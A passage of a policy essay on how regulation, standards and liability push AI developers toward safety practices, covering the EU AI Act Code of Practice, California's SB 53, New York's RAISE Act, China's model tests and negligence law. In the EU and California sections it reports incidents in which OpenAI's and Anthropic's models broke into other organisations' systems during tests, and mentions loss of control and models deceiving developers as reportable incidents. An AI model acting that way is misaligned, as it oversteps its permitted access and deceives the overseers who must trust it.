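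The other objection is that free tools put no pressure on anyone to use them. In the image audit, every company had access to a free library and open standards, yet only three of the 15 generators that did not disclose their model marked any images. This low uptake is a reason for a developer that gives a tool away to ask the app stores, hosting sites and large customers it deals with to require it. It doesn't justify keeping the tools private, since that would not have persuaded the other 12 generators' developers to mark their images.

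## Laws and standards that copy leading AI companies' practice

Legislators in the EU and several American states have begun to require safety practices that AI companies first adopted voluntarily. Anthropic chose to publish a safety framework in 2023, and California now requires large developers of the most advanced models to have one. China has written its own tests, which mostly concern what a chatbot may say. A court could make a safety method effectively compulsory by finding that a developer was negligent for not using it.

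| Law | Who has to comply | Main duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers that offer such models in the EU, with extra duties for the most advanced | Assess and reduce severe risks | Up to €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models, with the main duties for those with revenue over $500m | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Up to $1m per violation |
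| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same companies | Publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1m, then up to $3m for repeat violations |
| China's generative AI measures | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Pass content tests and register before launch | Orders to correct or suspend the service, and fines under other laws |

### The EU's Code of Practice

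The AI Act gives developers of the most advanced models only broad duties. They must test their models, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs in this group.

The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had started writing such frameworks on their own, and the practice became the standard way to comply with European law.

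The Code can also become stricter without anyone amending it. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) often requires signatories to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If one company develops a better test for dangerous abilities, its competitors may have to use it too. But a laggard can argue that the new test is still experimental, and the AI Office then needs enough expertise to challenge that claim.

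Kroet (2025) reports that some 26 companies initially signed the code of practice. The current list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. An earlier Commission list had 28, but none of the eight companies no longer listed was a leading developer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

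Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code, arguing that the rules hold back innovation and that Europe has taken "the wrong path on AI", according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either. The Code has reached some laggards, including Mistral, which signed it but still had no published safety framework in June 2026.

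Companies that refuse to sign the Code must still comply with the Act, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they have to demonstrate compliance by other means. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that they compare their own measures with the Code's, and warn that they may receive more requests for information. The Code is therefore a reference point even for Meta, which refused to sign it. For signatories, the Commission promises to concentrate on whether they follow the Code, which makes enforcement more predictable.

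### What the EU has enforced

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models and order a developer to reduce a risk (law firm WSGR, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026).

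OpenAI and Anthropic have faced the closest attention because their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked for more information in November, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

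*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December 2026 or January 2027. Publicly, the Commission confirms only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies. It has not announced a fine under these rules.

The case may depend on an exemption for research. Lawyers told reporters that the Act might not apply to incidents during testing, before a model goes on sale. The Commission could respond that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own research. If the lawyers are right, the Act has a large gap, because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it.

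These first cases concern the two companies with the best grades for their safety frameworks, and both companies had disclosed the incidents themselves. A regulator that relies on disclosure will tend to hear more from open companies than from secretive ones. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, complains that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Pisonero Hernández reported that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety earlier in 2026.

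### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law openly builds on what companies were already doing. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers had made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them were reporting enough to protect the public.

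The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Only developers whose corporate group had revenue above $500m in the previous year need a framework. Smaller developers have to publish basic facts about their models and report serious incidents. A company whose model falls below the compute threshold has no duties under the law, however dangerous the model is. The legislature acknowledged that such models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. American process safety rules had a similar gap and did not cover the reaction that caused the explosion at T2 Laboratories.

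A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and protection of the model's weights. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may not make misleading statements about whether it follows the framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

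A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1m per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Amendments had cut the maximum from $10m, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. For a company with $20bn in annual revenue, $1m is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600m, or 3%. In the threshold model, a $1m fine adds little to R, the gain that includes avoided penalties, unless the company commits many violations or fears the publicity more than the fine.

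Another amendment made some types of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm. A loss of control now counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer can count without any injury, but not in a test designed to elicit that behaviour. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, says that was a mistake. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weaker text to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill.

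California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena in September and sued the company in November, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The attorney general's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) objects to the external harm, arguing that the public should not have to pay for protection from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

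### Whether fines for broken promises reward vague ones

A company can avoid breaking its own policy by promising very little. Suppose one developer makes 20 specific promises and has a 5% chance of breaking each in a given year, which gives it a 64% chance of breaking at least one. A competitor that writes "may" in all 20 places could be much less careful and still have almost nothing to break.

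Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' frameworks already use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", even for major decisions such as pausing development. They add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53. Several Canadian chemical companies once refused to sign even a statement of good intentions, partly because they feared a court would enforce it.

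It is harder to show that the law has made frameworks vaguer. xAI and Google DeepMind weakened theirs in 2025, before the law took effect. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone in February 2026, a month after the law took effect, but attributed the change mainly to competition. These companies had commercial reasons to weaken their frameworks anyway, so the timing does little to show that the law was responsible.

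Supporters of the law can reply that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules, and that a bad rule could lock in a useless test. California instead requires companies to publicly address the same ten subjects, so outsiders can see who has promised less. A company must also justify each material change to its framework, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not clearly done. Because the law requires a framework, a company can no longer respond to criticism by withdrawing it.

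This reply is convincing about secrecy but less so about standards. Publication puts pressure on a company only if customers, investors or employees care what is in its framework, and several companies have published weak ones without obvious damage. So SB 53 is better suited to exposing a retreat than to making a laggard improve. The EU's Code does more to raise standards, because its signatories' frameworks have to meet criteria that the companies did not write alone. California could add minimum requirements later. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices in implementing the law to affect AI policy across the United States and abroad.

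### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so its effects are still untested. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and is setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois has since enacted a law of the same general type, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

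Congress has not passed an equivalent. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and called for a national law to override them. The safety accord he published in September 2026 is voluntary.

Five days before the accord, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). The bill would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections may help bills like this one, but Trump could still veto them.

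### China's tests

China regulates generative AI mainly through interim measures that took effect in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to that public. A service that could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. By March 2025 the government had registered 346 services.

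A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the tests and lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

1. It writes at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks.
2. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
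3. It asks at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95%.
4. It asks at least 300 harmless questions on sensitive subjects, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

The last step prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. The standard also requires checks on samples of the training data. A national standard with similar requirements replaced it in November 2025.

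The tests do not measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a serious cyberattack or escape human control. The 2024 document included an instruction for companies to pay attention to such dangers, but no test or pass mark for them. This may help explain why so few Chinese developers publish results on severe risks. DeepSeek and MiniMax went beyond these tests in December 2026 by adopting policies on such risks.

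China's rules show that a mandate can make companies invest in a safeguard that customers might not pay for. Companies must prevent politically sensitive content to launch in China, and Alibaba's free filter catches far more requests for it than Meta's does. But the government chose that priority itself, and a strict licence protects the public only from the harms it covers. A chatbot can pass all of China's tests without anyone checking its knowledge of dangerous viruses.

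### How standards bodies work, and how slowly

Laws often leave technical detail to standards bodies. SB 53 does this to a limited extent, requiring large developers only to describe how they take account of national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a standards body adopts a leading company's method, every large developer has to describe how it takes account of that method.

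The EU relies on standards more heavily for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. They missed that date, and the first main draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025. The EU then postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were not ready. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for most systems, a delay of 16 months, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, a delay of 12 months.

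National standards organisations send experts to the committee, and the work is mostly unpaid. Large companies can spare staff for years of meetings more easily than small firms or charities. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, found in 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. Companies bring knowledge the committee needs, but those with the weakest practices also have a reason to favour a standard they already meet.

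ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, came out in December 2023 after several years of work by delegates from many countries. To be certified, a company has to set objectives for its use of AI, assess the risks, assign responsibilities and review the results. An outside auditor then checks that this system exists and works. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

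The certificate does not mean that a model is safe. The standard applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI, including a bank with a chatbot, and sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Responsible Care's audits of management systems had the same weakness.

The Frontier Model Forum works faster because it needs the agreement of only a few companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes papers on subjects such as testing for biological risks, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Outsiders can use the papers for free. But all six companies already had frameworks by early 2025, and neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was a member. The papers are not binding, so the forum spreads methods mainly among companies that want them.

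### Agreements between competitors

A small group of AI companies could solve part of the adoption problem by agreeing not to release models without certain tests. Competition law makes this risky. American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to delay products may look like a cartel limiting supply.

American antitrust law does not always excuse an agreement between competitors because it is meant to improve safety. A society of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence, because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

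The American car industry gives a reason for such suspicion. In the 1950s the big manufacturers agreed to share patents on pollution controls without charging royalties. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using their cooperation, which could have helped the technology spread, to delay its introduction instead. If no company introduced the controls first, none would be under pressure to follow. The manufacturers settled without admitting guilt.

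Under competition law, AI companies can fairly safely publish test methods, warn each other about attacks and support a voluntary standard, if each company decides for itself what to do. Agreeing on a common release date or jointly refusing to deal with a careless competitor is much riskier. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett consider several ways for developers to stop work together when a model fails a safety test, and identify competition law as an obstacle to some of them. A legal requirement to pause would avoid most of the problem, since companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other.

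### The T.J. Hooper

Liability can make a method compulsory even without legislation. The best-known American case concerns two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, that were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Other tugs heard warnings on the radio and took shelter, but neither of these tugs had a working receiver.

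Although the owner could point out that few tug companies supplied radios, a federal appeals court found the tugs unseaworthy in 1932 for lacking them. Judge Learned Hand noted that a suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable, and wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but a court may decide that an entire industry has been careless.

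Radios were more common on tugs than this summary suggests. Many tugs had them, often owned by the captain or crew, and the trial judge had thought their use almost universal. The legal scholar Richard Epstein has argued that the court could have reached the same result by enforcing the custom rather than overriding it. On either reading, a company that lacks a cheap device its competitors use is in a weak legal position.

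### Could a court find an AI developer negligent?

An AI developer that leaves out a safety method its peers use would find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected it to use the method, because those peers have shown that it is practical. In a 2024 RAND report, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey conclude that developers may substantially increase their exposure to liability if they do not follow industry-leading safety practices, including thorough testing and strong safeguards against misuse.

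Hand later expressed the test for negligence as a formula. A company is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss. This compares the cost with everyone's losses, whereas a company in the threshold model counts only its own share, s. In the earlier invented example, a free method costs $10m and prevents $50m of expected harm, so it would be negligent to leave it out.

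The company that bears 10% of the harm did not adopt the method because it would do so only if it bore more than 20%. If victims have a probability q of recovering the rest of their losses from it in court, its expected share becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × q, which exceeds 20% when q is above about 11%. Liability could therefore change a laggard's decision even if most victims never win a case.

Reaching even 11% may be difficult. A fraud victim would have to find out which model the criminal used, then prove that the missing safeguard would have stopped the crime. The developer could reply that the criminal would have switched to another model. It could also argue that the criminal is responsible, although courts sometimes hold a company liable for failing to prevent a crime it could have foreseen. Some courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses.

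Law professor Gabriel Weil doubts that negligence is enough. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts will struggle to identify the precautions a developer should have taken, especially if nobody has invented them yet. He proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain kinds of harm even if it was careful. He would also allow extra damages in smaller cases that came close to a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for, so that the company pays for the risk before such a catastrophe happens.

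Strict liability would also give developers a reason to work on the innovation problem, since they could not defend themselves by pointing to what everyone else does. But a careful company may have to pay for harm it could not reasonably have prevented, which could discourage useful products. Negligence is better suited to the adoption problem, because a court can compare a developer's practice with a competitor's.

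Negligence claims could also partly offset the incentive to make vague promises. Vague wording may protect a developer from a fine under SB 53, but that would not make skipping a precaution reasonable. A victim's lawyers can use a detailed framework against a company that failed to follow it, but they can also compare a company that promised nothing with competitors that test their models and filter dangerous requests.
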